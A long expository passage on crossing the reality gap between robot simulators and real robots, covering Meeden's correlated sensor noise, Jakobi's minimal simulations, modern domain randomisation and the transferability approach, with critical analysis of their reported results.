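The two projects differed in more than their sensor models, and Miglino and colleagues' later success with look-up tables suggests that the treatment of noise mattered at least as much. Jakobi himself used small look-up tables in his 1997 work. Seth's simulator also used tables. It stored infrared readings for a robot at one fixed distance from a long flat wall and scaled them for other distances. In a corner, it calculated the readings for each wall separately and kept the higher value for each sensor. Although this approximation is rough, the controllers evolved with high noise still transferred.

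### A few more generations on the robot

When controllers lost performance on the real robot, both sampling projects also continued evolving them there. Jakobi and colleagues report that a few generations in the real world were enough to turn Nolfi's poorly transferring controllers into successful, robust ones. Miglino and colleagues found the same. In *From simulated to real robots*, Lund and Miglino (1996) recommended evolving controllers in simulation and then on the real robot, because doing most of the evolution in the simulator saves a great deal of time.

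In *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998), Lisa Meeden measured how much this second stage recovers while testing a new idea about noise. Simulators usually give each sensor independent noise. Meeden placed two real light sensors an inch apart, gave them separate circuit boards and batteries, and read both every second for a minute. Their readings were 98% correlated in a dim room, 76% with the overhead lights on, 85% with a 75-watt bulb two feet away, and only 5% with the bulb one foot away. Two simulated sensors with independent noise were 29% correlated by chance, so the smaller figures mean little, but chance clearly doesn't explain the 98%.

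Correlated noise matters to a controller that compares its left and right sensors. If both readings rise and fall together, the difference between them stays fairly steady, and a real robot can use it. A simulator with independent noise hides that information. Meeden's alternative splits the noise into a part that neighbouring sensors share and a part that each sensor has to itself:

reading = base value + shared noise + individual noise

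She tested it on a Khepera robot that stayed in one place and had to keep turning to face a light while a random disturbance shifted its heading every five steps. Fitness ranged from 0 to 1. She did ten runs for each noise model. Each run had fifty generations of 25 controllers in simulation, then five generations of ten controllers on the robot, starting from the best simulated one. The physical stage involved only fifty head-to-head comparisons between controllers, while the simulated stage involved 1,250.

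Fitness fell sharply after transfer under both noise models. It fell further with independent noise, but the difference was not statistically significant. Evolution on the robot then recovered most of the loss. With 5% noise overall, the final controllers had an average fitness of 0.795 if they came from the simulator with partly shared noise and 0.763 if they came from the one with independent noise, a small but significant difference. With 10% noise, the averages were 0.770 and 0.757, and the two models performed similarly.

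Meeden concludes that the more realistic noise significantly improved transfer. Her figures support only the narrower claim that it gave evolution on the robot a slightly better starting point. Neither noise model prevented the initial drop in performance, and the few generations of evolution on the robot improved the controllers far more than the choice of noise model did.

Those few generations can repair a controller only if a similar one works well. This is probably the case for a Khepera turning towards a lamp, since small changes to its network will adjust how far and how fast it turns. It often would not have been the case for the quadruped with two parameters, because many of its best simulated gaits were too different from any that worked on the robot for a few generations of mutation and selection to reach one.

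## Can a crude but randomised simulation transfer better than a careful one?

The Khepera simulators of the mid-1990s were meant to copy the robot, down to the noise in its sensors. In 1997 Nick Jakobi proposed that a designer could instead leave most of the world out of a simulation and model the rest crudely, as long as everything a controller should not rely on varied randomly from trial to trial. He named this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis and called such simulators minimal simulations.

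Every simulator includes only some features of the real world, and it gets those slightly wrong. Jakobi points out that this does no harm to a controller that doesn't use the missing or inaccurate parts. If a controller steers only by its distance from the nearest wall, a simulator that gets wall distances right is as good for it as a perfect copy of the world. Jakobi wanted to model a few things and stop controllers from using anything else, whereas most researchers had tried to model everything a controller might use.

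### What a controller may rely on

Jakobi's "base set" is the set of robot-environment interactions that the designer deliberately models, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. When the simulated robot meets something outside the base set, the program still has to return a value, so the designer must make one up. These made-up values create what he calls "implementation aspects", features of the simulation that have no counterpart in reality but that a controller could come to depend on.

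Some implementation aspects are easy to miss. Suppose a designer knows only that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. The simulator could return 7 every time, or values from across the whole range. The range belongs to the base set, but the pattern of values within it is an implementation aspect, because the designer made it up.

A controller is base set exclusive if it depends on the base set and on nothing else. It is base set robust if it can still do the task when the model of the base set is somewhat wrong. Jakobi argues that a controller with both properties will cross the reality gap, which is close to being true by definition. The part that needs evidence is his recipe for making evolution produce such controllers:

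1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulation that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller depending on any of them can't score well reliably.
3. Vary the base set aspects from trial to trial as well, enough to cover the model's likely errors but not so much that nothing evolves.

The recipe selects against controllers that exploit the simulator. A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials. One that depends on an implementation aspect will do well in some trials and badly in others, so a controller that ignores that aspect will overtake it.

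Jakobi presents the hypothesis as a methodology to be judged by its usefulness, not as a claim that an experiment could prove false. This makes it hard to refute. When a controller fails on the robot, a defender can always reply that the designer varied too little in the simulation, or the wrong things.

### Why the variation has to come between trials

Adding a lot of noise to everything outside the base set is not enough, because a controller can come to rely on noise that is present in every trial. The 1995 light-seeker, for example, needed doubled noise to move forward.

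The sensor with the range from 0 to 13 shows the difference. Suppose the simulator draws a new value evenly from that range ten times a second, in every trial. The individual readings are unpredictable, but their average over ten seconds is typically within about 0.4 of 6.5, so a controller with a little memory can recognise the object by its average. That controller would fail on the robot, where the same object might return a steady 3. Now suppose the simulator instead picks a new pattern at the start of each trial, such as a constant 3, a constant 12 or a rapid flicker. The controller can then no longer use the average and can depend only on the range.

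Real sensors are also noisy within a trial. Jakobi treats this noise as part of the base set, so the simulation should include it and vary it like the rest of the set.

The method fails if all the versions of the simulator share a flaw. Jakobi accepts that the different instances of an implementation aspect must have nothing in common, and that this may be very difficult to ensure. He expects that, with enough variation, controllers will evolve to ignore an aspect much more easily than to use a hidden regularity in it. That is a guess about how the search will go, and exploits such as Karl Sims's twitching creatures are a reason to be cautious about it. Designers can vary only what they have thought of. For example, the designer of a walking robot might vary the slipperiness of the floor over a wide range but leave the simulated feet always stopping dead when they land. A gait that depends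 on this will score well in every version.

### Two corridors in place of a maze

Jakobi first tried the method on a task that needs memory. A Khepera robot drives up a corridor and passes through a beam of light shining from the left or the right. The corridor ends at a T-junction, where the robot has to turn towards the side the light came from.

His simulation contained no T-junction. A Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze their readings match those in an endless straight corridor. The base set could therefore be very small: how the robot moves in response to motor signals, how the infrared sensors respond to straight corridor walls, and how the light sensors respond to a bright light. The program was about 300 lines long and used two look-up tables with 152 values in total.

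In each trial the simulated robot drove along one corridor for a set distance. The program then turned it through 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor, facing the side wall. The view ahead was accurate, with a wall in front and open space on both sides, but behind the robot was a continuous wall where a real robot would have the opening it had just come through. Jakobi therefore treated the stretch of wall where the opening should have been, and about 5 cm on either side of it, as an implementation aspect. In some trials the sensors facing it returned their maximum value, and in others a low value or random ones. A controller could score reliably only if it ignored what was behind it when it chose which way to turn.

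He also redrew these quantities at the start of each trial:

| Quantity | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead |
| Distance *a*, beyond which a sensor reads zero | 7.1 to 10.1 cm |
| Distance *b*, within which a sensor reads its maximum | 4.1 to 6.1 cm |

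Between *b* and *a* the sensor reading falls in a straight line. For a wall at distance *d* from the centre of the robot,

reading ÷ maximum reading = (*a* − *d*) / (*a* − *b*)

This model is much cruder than the fitted infrared model of 1995, and its readings change greatly when the constants are redrawn. A wall at 7 cm gives about 3% of the maximum reading if *a* is 7.1 and *b* is 4.1, but 78% if *a* is 10.1 and *b* is 6.1. A controller that turns only at a particular reading will therefore hit the wall in some trials. Jakobi also added a random offset to the wheel speeds in each trial, so that a robot told to go straight would drive in a curve.

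Fitness was the distance travelled plus a bonus of 100 for a correct turn, averaged over ten trials. A controller that ignores the light and always turns left has a one in 1,024 chance of turning correctly all ten times. A run involved about 300,000 evaluations, so if every controller guessed, nearly 300 evaluations would produce ten correct turns by luck. Jakobi's algorithm scored both parents again whenever they produced offspring, so a lucky controller soon lost its advantage.

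Good controllers consistently evolved within about 1,000 generations. That took four hours on a workstation, and the same trials would have taken a real robot more than 17 months. Jakobi tested one of the evolved networks on a Khepera robot in 60 consecutive trials, using corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even in the 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any in the simulation.

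Sixty successes out of sixty are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and they are weak evidence of how other controllers from the same simulation would perform. When Koos, Mouret and Doncieux later re-implemented the method, it succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs.

### A triangle under flickering lights

Jakobi's other test used vision, the main reason Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had doubted simulation in 1992. They had responded by building the Sussex gantry robot so that they could evolve vision directly on a real robot. It hangs from a girder above a small arena and uses a camera and a rotating mirror to see. A controller drives it like a two-wheeled robot, setting left and right wheel speeds that motors convert into movement. The robot can return to its starting point by itself, so evolution can run unattended.

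Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved controllers on this machine in stages. The robot had to approach a wide white target, then a narrow one, and finally a white triangle but not a white rectangle. Each network took its visual input from up to three circular patches of the camera image, whose size and position evolved along with the network. The population had 30 members, and each generation took about an hour and a half. For the early tasks, they started with 30 copies of one random controller whose behaviour they found interesting. The last stage took about 15 generations.

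Although these controllers evolved in the real world, they still came to depend on incidental features of their environment. Those that worked well by day did not work well at night under artificial light, and vice versa. Some relied on other bright features of the arena, and when Harvey and colleagues started them from new positions or moved the target, they tended to chase spots of reflected light. An evaluation lasted only about three minutes, so no controller had to cope with slow changes in the light. A laboratory with steady lighting also exposes controllers to only one set of conditions.

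According to Phil Husbands, whom Jakobi cites, the triangle-finding controllers were about 80% reliable under certain lighting conditions. They failed if someone opened the blinds or the overhead lights were not on in the right way. The Sussex researchers then hung lamps above the arena. These "disco lights" flashed at different frequencies, and the controllers failed completely with them on.

Jakobi chose the disco lights as his test. Simulating them accurately would have been very hard, so he modelled only what stayed true while they flashed. On the camera's brightness scale of 0 to 15, a pixel showing a black wall almost always read between 0 and 13, and one showing a white shape read 14 or 15. These ranges and the robot's movement made up the whole base set.

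At the start of each trial, the program chose whether the pixel values within each range would change at random over time, change only when the robot turned, or stay the same throughout. Pixels that fell on the floor or ceiling could take any value from 0 to 15, which made them useless.

The base set also needed a lot of variation because the gantry was a poor machine. Its mirror was slightly warped and not quite at 45 degrees, its rollers slid instead of rolling, and its drive belts were loose. Jakobi therefore shifted the camera's view by up to 8 degrees vertically and 3 degrees horizontally between trials, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm, and varied the robot's momentum and wheel speeds.

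The network Jakobi tested had evolved for nearly 6,000 generations. The run took about 12 hours on a workstation and simulated more than three years of trials. On the gantry, with the disco lights on, the robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. In one of the five failures, Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the light. In three others, the robot spun past the triangle and ran out of time. He could not explain the fifth, in which the robot drove into a wall.

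This striking result doesn't show that simulation beats hardware evolution on equal terms. Jakobi used a different kind of network, a different genetic encoding and a larger population. He says the 1994 experiment took 36 hours, which at an hour and a half per generation allows roughly 700 evaluations of controllers, while his own run had about 600,000. A fairer conclusion is that a crude simulation ran fast enough to allow much more evolution, under much more varied lighting, than the hardware could.

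Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, describe more than fifty successful controllers for the gantry, built from four kinds of network. A controller counted as successful if it reached the triangle in at least thirty successive trials on the real robot, with the lights flashing and the shapes in random positions. They don't report how many controllers did well in simulation and then failed, so a success rate can't be calculated.

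### An eight-legged robot

A minimal simulation seems least suited to walking, where the outcome depends on many contacts with the ground. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a robot about 30 cm long with eight legs and sixteen motors. It had to walk forwards, turn away from objects detected by its infrared sensors, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers. Predicting what happens when its legs clash or its belly drags along the floor would take a lot of measurement.

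He solved this by leaving those events out of the simulation. A robot that walks well doesn't clash its legs or drag its belly, so the simulation only has to model good walking accurately and give bad walking a low score.

The model calculates the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the contributions of the four legs on that side. Each leg contributes the distance it moves backwards or forwards, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer the leg is to the ground. Suppose two low legs, with a factor of 0.8, each push the robot forwards by 0.1, while two raised legs, with a factor of 0.2, each swing the other way by the same amount. Each low leg then adds 0.08 to the side's speed and each raised leg subtracts 0.02, for a total forward speed of 0.12.

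This is physically wrong, because a leg in the air can't push the robot. But a controller gets the highest speed by pressing down the legs that push the right way and lifting the others as high as possible, which is how a real robot should walk. The fitness function also penalised dragging the belly and losing balance.

Reliable controllers evolved in practically every run, within about 3,500 generations or 14 hours of computing. Jakobi says they made the real robot walk, turn and back away satisfactorily. The legs had no position sensors, so he could not publish recordings of their movement. He also does not report the number of trials or failures.

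This case supports leaving details out of a simulation more strongly than it supports randomisation. Jakobi varied only the order in which the controller met the four test situations. He found that the model was close enough to reality during good walking, and that its sensor readings were too simple to contain anything misleading.

The approach also depends on the movements that work being the easiest to model. This is true of an eight-legged robot, which can walk well while keeping its balance at every moment. Jakobi warns that for many robots the successful movements may not be obvious in advance, or may be no different in kind from the rest. For example, the fastest simulated gaits of the four-legged robot of Mouret and his colleagues depended on how its feet slipped, and a designer could not have left slipping out of the simulation without first knowing which gaits would avoid it.

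### What the designer has to know, and how much variation evolution can stand

Mataric and Cliff had argued that more complex robots and behaviours would need ever more complex simulators. Jakobi replies that the difficulty depends only on the base set. A Khepera could learn to follow a series of lights through a large maze, and the simulation would still need only straight corridors. This holds if the designer can say in advance which interactions are enough for the task. Choosing them in advance also rules out any solution that uses a feature of the world the designer didn't think of, and finding such solutions was one of the attractions of evolution.

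Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, looks for a method that needs less knowledge of the task. He adds random noise to the neural network's weights each time the program builds it from its genotype, rather than to the simulated world, so a controller must work in many slightly different versions. He evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall, then tested them with varying floor friction, which had not varied during evolution. The controllers evolved with noisy weights performed about as well as before, while those evolved without noise performed significantly worse. However, varying friction is a milder test than reality, and Stanton did not test a physical robot.

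The other difficulty is that a very inaccurate simulation needs a lot of variation, and Jakobi accepts that beyond some point reliable controllers won't evolve. He had this problem on the gantry, where he first used the same kind of network as in 1994 and repeatedly failed to evolve a reliable controller. The limit wasn't fixed, since by 1998 Jakobi and colleagues had evolved successful controllers of that kind, though these took at least 6,000 generations. Many networks of a newer design, in which simulated gases spread between the units and change how they respond, needed fewer than 500.

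Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, propose a way to measure how much variation a search is facing. They test every member of the population twice, under independently drawn conditions, and rank the members each time. The impact of variation is the average change in rank, divided by the largest possible change. If the ranks are pure luck, it comes to about 0.333, so they define

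signal = (0.333 − impact) / 0.333

When the starting posture varied by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the signal was 25% for a simulated hopping robot and 3% for a simulated humanoid. The hopper evolved an effective gait despite the noise, but the humanoid failed to walk. With only 0.03 radians of variation, the humanoid learned to walk in most runs.

Averaging over more trials did not always help. Going from one trial to as many as ten improved three of the five simulated robots, made no significant difference to one and made another worse, even when the extra computing time was disregarded. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that averaging can favour mediocre but reliable behaviour. Variation can also improve performance. Under one of their reward functions, robots tended to collect points for standing still. Stronger motor noise made this less likely, and the resulting robots did better even in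 tests with very little noise.

Jakobi's own evidence also has a gap. In 1997 he reported no runs of the T-maze or gantry task without random variation, and none in a carefully built simulator. His results show that a crude, randomised simulation can be good enough, but not how much of the success came from the randomisation or whether a careful simulator would have done worse.

### Domain randomisation

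Machine-learning researchers took up much the same idea two decades later under the name domain randomisation, which means training a controller, or policy, across many randomly varied versions of a simulator. Two papers are usually cited. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Josh Tobin and colleagues varied the appearance of simulated scenes so that a network trained on them could locate real objects. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Xue Bin Peng and colleagues varied the physics while training a robot arm to push an object to a target.

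The method is now the most widely adopted way of moving walking controllers from simulation to robots, according to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026). But current practice is less radical than Jakobi's. Engineers usually set the simulator's central values as close to the real robot as they can, using measurements or the manufacturer's data, and then randomise around them. Because the simulator is both careful and randomised, it is hard to tell whether the care or the randomisation explains successful transfer.

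Where researchers have tested the randomisation separately, it can matter a great deal. *VLK*, a system in which a humanoid robot acts on camera images, offers a modern counterpart to the disco lights. The *VLK* (2026) experiments compared four ways of training the robot to walk through a laboratory scene in which the lighting and camera conditions changed:

| Varied during training | Successful walks |
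| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Camera and lighting | 90% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the lighting. These tests are a favourable case because they took place in simulation, with the same kinds of variation as in training. They show that the robot learned to ignore what the designers had varied, but not how it would cope with other kinds of change.

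Training across so many versions no longer has to be slow. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training two humanoid robots, the G1 and the T1, to follow speed commands in that time. The training varied the robots' mass, floor friction, motor settings and delays, and included pushes. Two fast learning algorithms coped with the hardest version, which had a push every one to three seconds, but PPO, a standard algorithm, struggled. As on the gantry, how much variation training could tolerate depended on the learning method.

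### What randomisation costs, and what it misses

A controller that has to work on both slippery and rough floors, with both a light and a heavy body, can't be ideal for the one robot it will run on. Cha and colleagues describe choosing the range of simulated conditions as a balance between generalisation and performance. Ideally the range includes the real robot, but widening it further means the controller must also work on robots it will never control.

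Randomisation can also spoil the style of a movement. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoid robots learn to move from recordings of people. Training begins on flat ground so that the controller learns the human style before it trains on rough terrain.

In the same work, when the team first ran its final controller on a Unitree G1, the robot's ankles were much too stiff. They added rough terrain to the simulation, which exposed the simulated robot to many more ankle angles and impacts. Another humanoid, the Atlas R1, had a lot of static friction in its ankle mechanism, so for that robot they varied the joint friction. Using a physical robot's behaviour to find what the simulation left out is sensible, but it means that the list of things to vary comes partly from physical trials.

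Some errors are beyond the reach of any such list. Cha and colleagues make this precise by writing the equation of motion of a robot whose simulator has randomised parameters *p*:

inertia + velocity effects + gravity + contact = motor torque + τ(*s*, *p*)

The terms on the left are the forces at the joints in the unaltered simulator. Changing the masses, friction or motor strength has the same effect as adding a torque τ that depends on the robot's current state *s*. Each setting of *p* gives a different τ, but the simulator's equations fix the family of functions it can belong to. Randomisation covers the reality gap only if the real robot's deviation from the simulator belongs to that family. If the motor model has no equation for the way a gear lags when it reverses direction, no choice of *p* will produce that lag, and every randomised version of the simulator will share the flaw, which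 is the problem Jakobi described.

Their remedy is to draw τ from a much larger family. At the start of each training episode, the program creates a small neural network with random weights, which takes in the robot's state and outputs extra joint torques, up to a set limit. The controller therefore has to cope with a new, arbitrary set of physical errors in every episode. These errors aren't meant to reproduce real ones, since the network isn't fitted to measurements. On TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid, controllers trained this way walked without further training on the robot and tolerated unfamiliar errors better than those trained with existing methods.

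Random joint torques leave the designer less to anticipate, but the designer still has to set their size. The torques also can't imitate a camera or sensor that returns the wrong value. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a legged robot's controller in a learned model of the robot's dynamics instead of relying on fixed ranges of variation.

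## Can evolution learn to avoid what the simulator gets wrong?

Noise, minimal simulations and domain randomisation all depend on a designer who can list in advance what the simulator might get wrong. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed a method that needs no such list. Their transferability approach leaves the simulator unchanged, tests a few candidates on the robot, and uses the results to estimate which other candidates the simulator models accurately. Evolution then favours candidates that score well in simulation and that the simulator probably models accurately.

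Evolution can learn to avoid the simulator's errors only if the simulator is accurate for at least some good behaviours. Mouret and colleagues take that as their basic hypothesis and expect it to hold for many physical systems, because physicists have studied rigid bodies since the seventeenth century. It held for the quadruped, as their map of its search space shows a small zone of gaits with which it walked well both in simulation and in reality.

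### Measuring disparity, then predicting it

Transferability is how closely a controller's behaviour on the robot matches its behaviour in simulation. The experimenter measures it by running the controller in both and computing the difference between the two behaviours, called the disparity.

One could compare two walks by the distance covered, the path of the robot's body, the angle of every joint, or the contacts between feet and floor, among other measures. For the quadruped, Mouret and colleagues added up the squared distances between corresponding points on the simulated and real paths of the robot's centre. This is stricter than comparing the distance covered, because a gait that curves left in simulation and right on the robot may cover the same distance both times. They also mapped the disparity in distance covered, and both maps showed that the simulated peak in the top left corner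 did not transfer, while much of the other high peak did.

Measuring each disparity requires a physical trial, so the method measures a few and predicts the rest with a surrogate model fitted to those measurements. The quadruped's surrogate took three inputs from the simulation: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre, and its final heading. These were used instead of the genotype, the more obvious input, because the relation between genotype and behaviour is often complicated and a neural network is awkward to feed into a formula. Using simulated behaviour also makes some exploits easy to detect. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a surrogate that uses height can detect this after very few tests.

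The formula is inverse distance weighting. To predict the disparity of an untested candidate *x*, it averages the measured disparities *Dᵢ*, with more weight on the tested candidates *xᵢ* that behaved most like *x* in simulation. In its usual form,

predicted disparity of *x* = Σ *wᵢDᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (distance from *x* to *xᵢ*)²

Suppose the robot has tried three gaits, with disparities of 50, 800 and 300, and an untested gait lies at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from them. The weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, so the predicted disparity is (50 + 200 + 18.75) / 1.3125, or about 205. If a fourth test then finds a disparity of 700 in a gait only 0.5 away, that test gets a weight of 4, more than the other three together, and the prediction rises to about 578.

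The surrogate's prediction is a weighted average of the disparities measured so far, so it can't predict that a gait will transfer worse than every gait already tested. A gait unlike any tested one gets a prediction close to the average of all the tests, though an engineer would probably be more suspicious of it. Evolution could therefore exploit the surrogate much as it exploits the simulator, by moving into regions where no test has yet found a high disparity. The main defence is to keep testing as the population moves.

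### Selecting for two things at once

For the quadruped, the whole procedure went like this:

1. Test a few gaits on the robot to give the surrogate something to work with.
2. In each generation, simulate all 40 gaits in the population. The simulator returns each one's fitness, and the surrogate predicts its disparity.
3. Select parents on both numbers and produce the next generation.
4. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the rest on the robot, measure its disparity, and add it to the surrogate's data.
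5. After 200 generations, set a limit on predicted disparity and take the gait with the highest simulated fitness among those within it.

This adds up to about 8,000 simulated walks and about 11 real ones.

The third step needs a way to compare gaits on two scales. A single score, such as fitness minus some multiple of disparity, would force the designer to decide beforehand how many millimetres of distance a unit of disparity is worth. Mouret and colleagues postponed that decision by using NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective algorithm. It treats one candidate as better than another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fast gait with high disparity and a slower gait with low disparity can therefore both survive, while a gait that is slower and has higher disparity than another ranks below it. Someone still has to weigh distance against disparity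 in the last step, when setting the limit.

The full version of the method adds a diversity objective, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from the rest of the population. Without it, the population could settle on one kind of behaviour before the robot had tried any others.

Mouret and colleagues use trials on the robot to predict disparity rather than real fitness, which they argue is harder to predict. A model that uses a description of the controller to predict how far a robot will walk is in effect a new simulator, and a few trials don't provide enough data for it to learn the laws of motion. Predicting that a gait will fail to transfer may take only a simple rule, such as a limit on how fast the legs move. They also tested fitness surrogates, using inverse distance weighting and Kriging, a more sophisticated form of interpolation. On the robot, the resulting gaits were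 better than those from simulation alone but not significantly better than those from a search on the robot without any simulator.

### Ten runs out of ten in a T-maze

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux compared their method with several others on a version of Jakobi's T-maze, using an e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. The simulator, Fastsim, is a simple two-dimensional program that calculates how a wheeled robot moves without modelling forces. Each method had ten runs:

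| Method | Runs that succeeded on the robot |
| --- | --- |
| Transferability approach | 10 of 10 |
| Simulation only | 3 of 10 |
| Simulation, then local search on the robot | 3 of 10 |
| Noise-based method modelled on Jakobi's | 3 of 10 |
| Search on the robot only | Worse than 3 of 10 |

The transferability runs needed about six physical trials each. Ten runs per method are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but if both methods were equally reliable, a difference as large as ten successes against three would occur only about three times in a thousand.

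Koos and his colleagues also ran the evolved controllers in varied versions of the simulation. Those from the noise-based method solved 83% of the variations, and those from the transferability approach solved 19%. Someone choosing from these simulation results alone would have picked the noise-based controllers, most of which failed in the real maze.

The way each group of controllers evolved helps explain this result. The noise-trained controllers had evolved under this sort of variation, so their 83% mainly shows that the training worked. It doesn't measure how they would handle errors common to all the variations. The transferable controllers had been selected only to work in the standard simulation and one real maze, not to tolerate other conditions. Their 19% also gives little reason to expect them to cope with changes to the real maze.

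### How fair was the comparison?

Jakobi's own T-maze controller never failed in 60 trials. One controller's record doesn't contradict a success rate of 3 runs in 10, but differences in how the method was applied may explain the contrast. Koos and his colleagues had to rebuild Jakobi's method from incomplete descriptions, and they used fewer evaluations than he had. Jakobi also knew his own simulation well, and his method depends heavily on the designer's choices.

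Mouret and colleagues see this as a defect of the method, because Jakobi gave no general procedure for choosing what to vary or by how much, and so using it takes many experiments and a lot of fine-tuning. I think they are right about the difficulty, but it also means that the 3 out of 10 result measures how well one team could reconstruct the method and is a poor guide to how well the method can work.

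The stopping rule matters more. Only the transferability runs could stop as soon as a controller succeeded on the robot. Suppose instead that someone did six separate runs in plain simulation, tried each winner on the robot, and kept one that worked. If each winner has a 30% chance of working, as the simulation-only result suggests, at least one of the six will work with probability

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

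There is about a 29% chance that ten such attempts would all succeed. This method uses neither a surrogate nor disparity, and it needs about as many physical trials, plus some extra computing. The experiment didn't test it, so we can't tell from the T-maze result how much predicting disparity contributed. Much of the advantage may have come from trying several different controllers on the robot and keeping a good one.

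The local-search results fit this reading. Local search also used physical trials, but on slight variations of a single controller, and it succeeded no more often than simulation alone.

### The quadruped again

In the walking robot experiment, the chosen gaits covered an average of 906 mm in simulation and 848 mm on the robot. Gaits selected on simulated distance alone had averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot. The method therefore reduced the simulated distance by 30% but roughly doubled the real distance, and the difference between the two averages fell from 883 mm to 58 mm. Early stopping can't explain this result, because each run lasted the full 200 generations.

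This is good evidence that predicted disparity can steer evolution away from simulator exploits, but the evidence that it beats the alternatives is weaker. Mouret and colleagues also evolved gaits directly on the robot in 20 trials, with a population of four over five generations. Their short paper reports that gaits from the transferability approach travelled farthest on the real robot (*p* ≤ 0.006). But the fuller journal article gives only *p* < 0.1 against the search on the robot, which is not a clear lead. The advantage over local search is clearer, since ten steps of adjustment on the robot significantly improved the gaits from simulation but left them much worse than the transferable ones.

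Searching directly on the robot was competitive here because the task was easy. The controller had only two parameters, and many settings of them made the robot walk well, so 20 ten-second trials could make substantial progress. With a hundred network weights to set, 20 trials would barely begin the search, and a simulator would be much more useful. It is unclear whether ten or so disparities would still be enough for a useful surrogate in that case. Of the two experiments, only the T-maze provides evidence on this, and its stopping rule makes that evidence hard to interpret.

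### Good gaits that the method never finds

The transferability approach found neither the best simulated gait nor the best real one, each of which covered about 1,500 mm. Mouret and colleagues had expected this kind of limitation, because the best gaits on the robot are probably finely tuned to real effects that the simulator reproduces badly.

The search can lose a good gait in two ways. If the gait performs poorly in simulation, it gets a low fitness and probably never reaches the robot. If it performs well in simulation but follows a different path in reality, the disparity counts against it even when the real path is just as good. Disparity counts against a robot that does better than its simulation as well as one that does worse, so the vehicle controllers that did better in reality than in simulation would have looked poorly transferable.

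The method loses more when fewer of the good behaviours are simulated well. If the simulator got every fast gait wrong, the method would select a slow one. Disparity can't be the only objective, because a robot that stands still has almost none. A definition in a recent survey has the same problem. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in a controller's score between the two. It then defines the aim of transfer as minimising the performance gap. Taken literally, that aim is fully met by a robot that fails equally badly in both environments.

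Engineers often restrict a robot by hand to behaviour that is easy to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend running robots slowly at first and avoiding aggressive manoeuvres, because slow movement is less sensitive to modelling errors and delays. The transferability approach can learn a similar restriction from a few trials, and it doesn't rule out a fast movement that happens to transfer.

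### Simulators that report their own confidence

By 2017, Mouret's group had used the idea on several robots, including a six-legged one that had to keep walking after it was damaged. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) had also used it in a method for evolving many gaits at once. This work led Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis to doubt that any simulator would ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make the gap easy to cross. They proposed that simulators should return two numbers for each behaviour, a predicted fitness and a confidence in that prediction.

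They argue, as the short paper does, that it is easier to learn where a simulator fails than how to correct it. If a simulator leaves out aerodynamics, twenty experiments on a robot won't be enough to build a good model of air, but they may be enough to show which behaviours depend on it. Many exploits of simulator errors, such as exploding robots, are also easy to dismiss once someone has seen an example.

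They suggest two ways to get the confidence figure. The first is to run each behaviour many times with slightly different parameters, such as floor friction, and measure how much the fitness varies. A gait whose score collapses when friction changes by a tenth would get low confidence. The second is to use a shared online database where users of the same simulator record how its results performed on real robots.

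The group's own T-maze data count against the first suggestion. A confidence score based on such variations would have ranked the noise-trained controllers far above the transferable ones, but the transferable ones did better on the real robot. Like domain randomisation, the suggestion also can't detect effects that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator didn't model air, varying friction wouldn't expose the error, and the confidence score could still be high. The database avoids this problem because it records real outcomes, but it needs many people using the same simulator and similar robots.

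Later methods attach an error estimate to a simulator in other ways. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) takes an approach close in form to the transferability idea. It trains a neural network, the "simulation gap function", on a finite set of measurements to estimate how far a mathematical model is from the truth in any state, and gives formal guarantees that also cover states without measurements. In its two case studies, however, the "truth" is a more detailed simulator, so the guarantees don't cover errors that this simulator shares with other simulators.

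*Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Zhao, Pfefferkorn et al., 2025) tunes vehicle controllers with many simulated tests and very few real ones. It links the two kinds of test with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. That uncertainty normally grows far from any test, whereas inverse distance weighting just predicts the average there.

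A fixed controller is an easier case, because nothing is searching for the simulator's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the real success rate of a robot arm's controller from many simulated trials and a few that they run both ways:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

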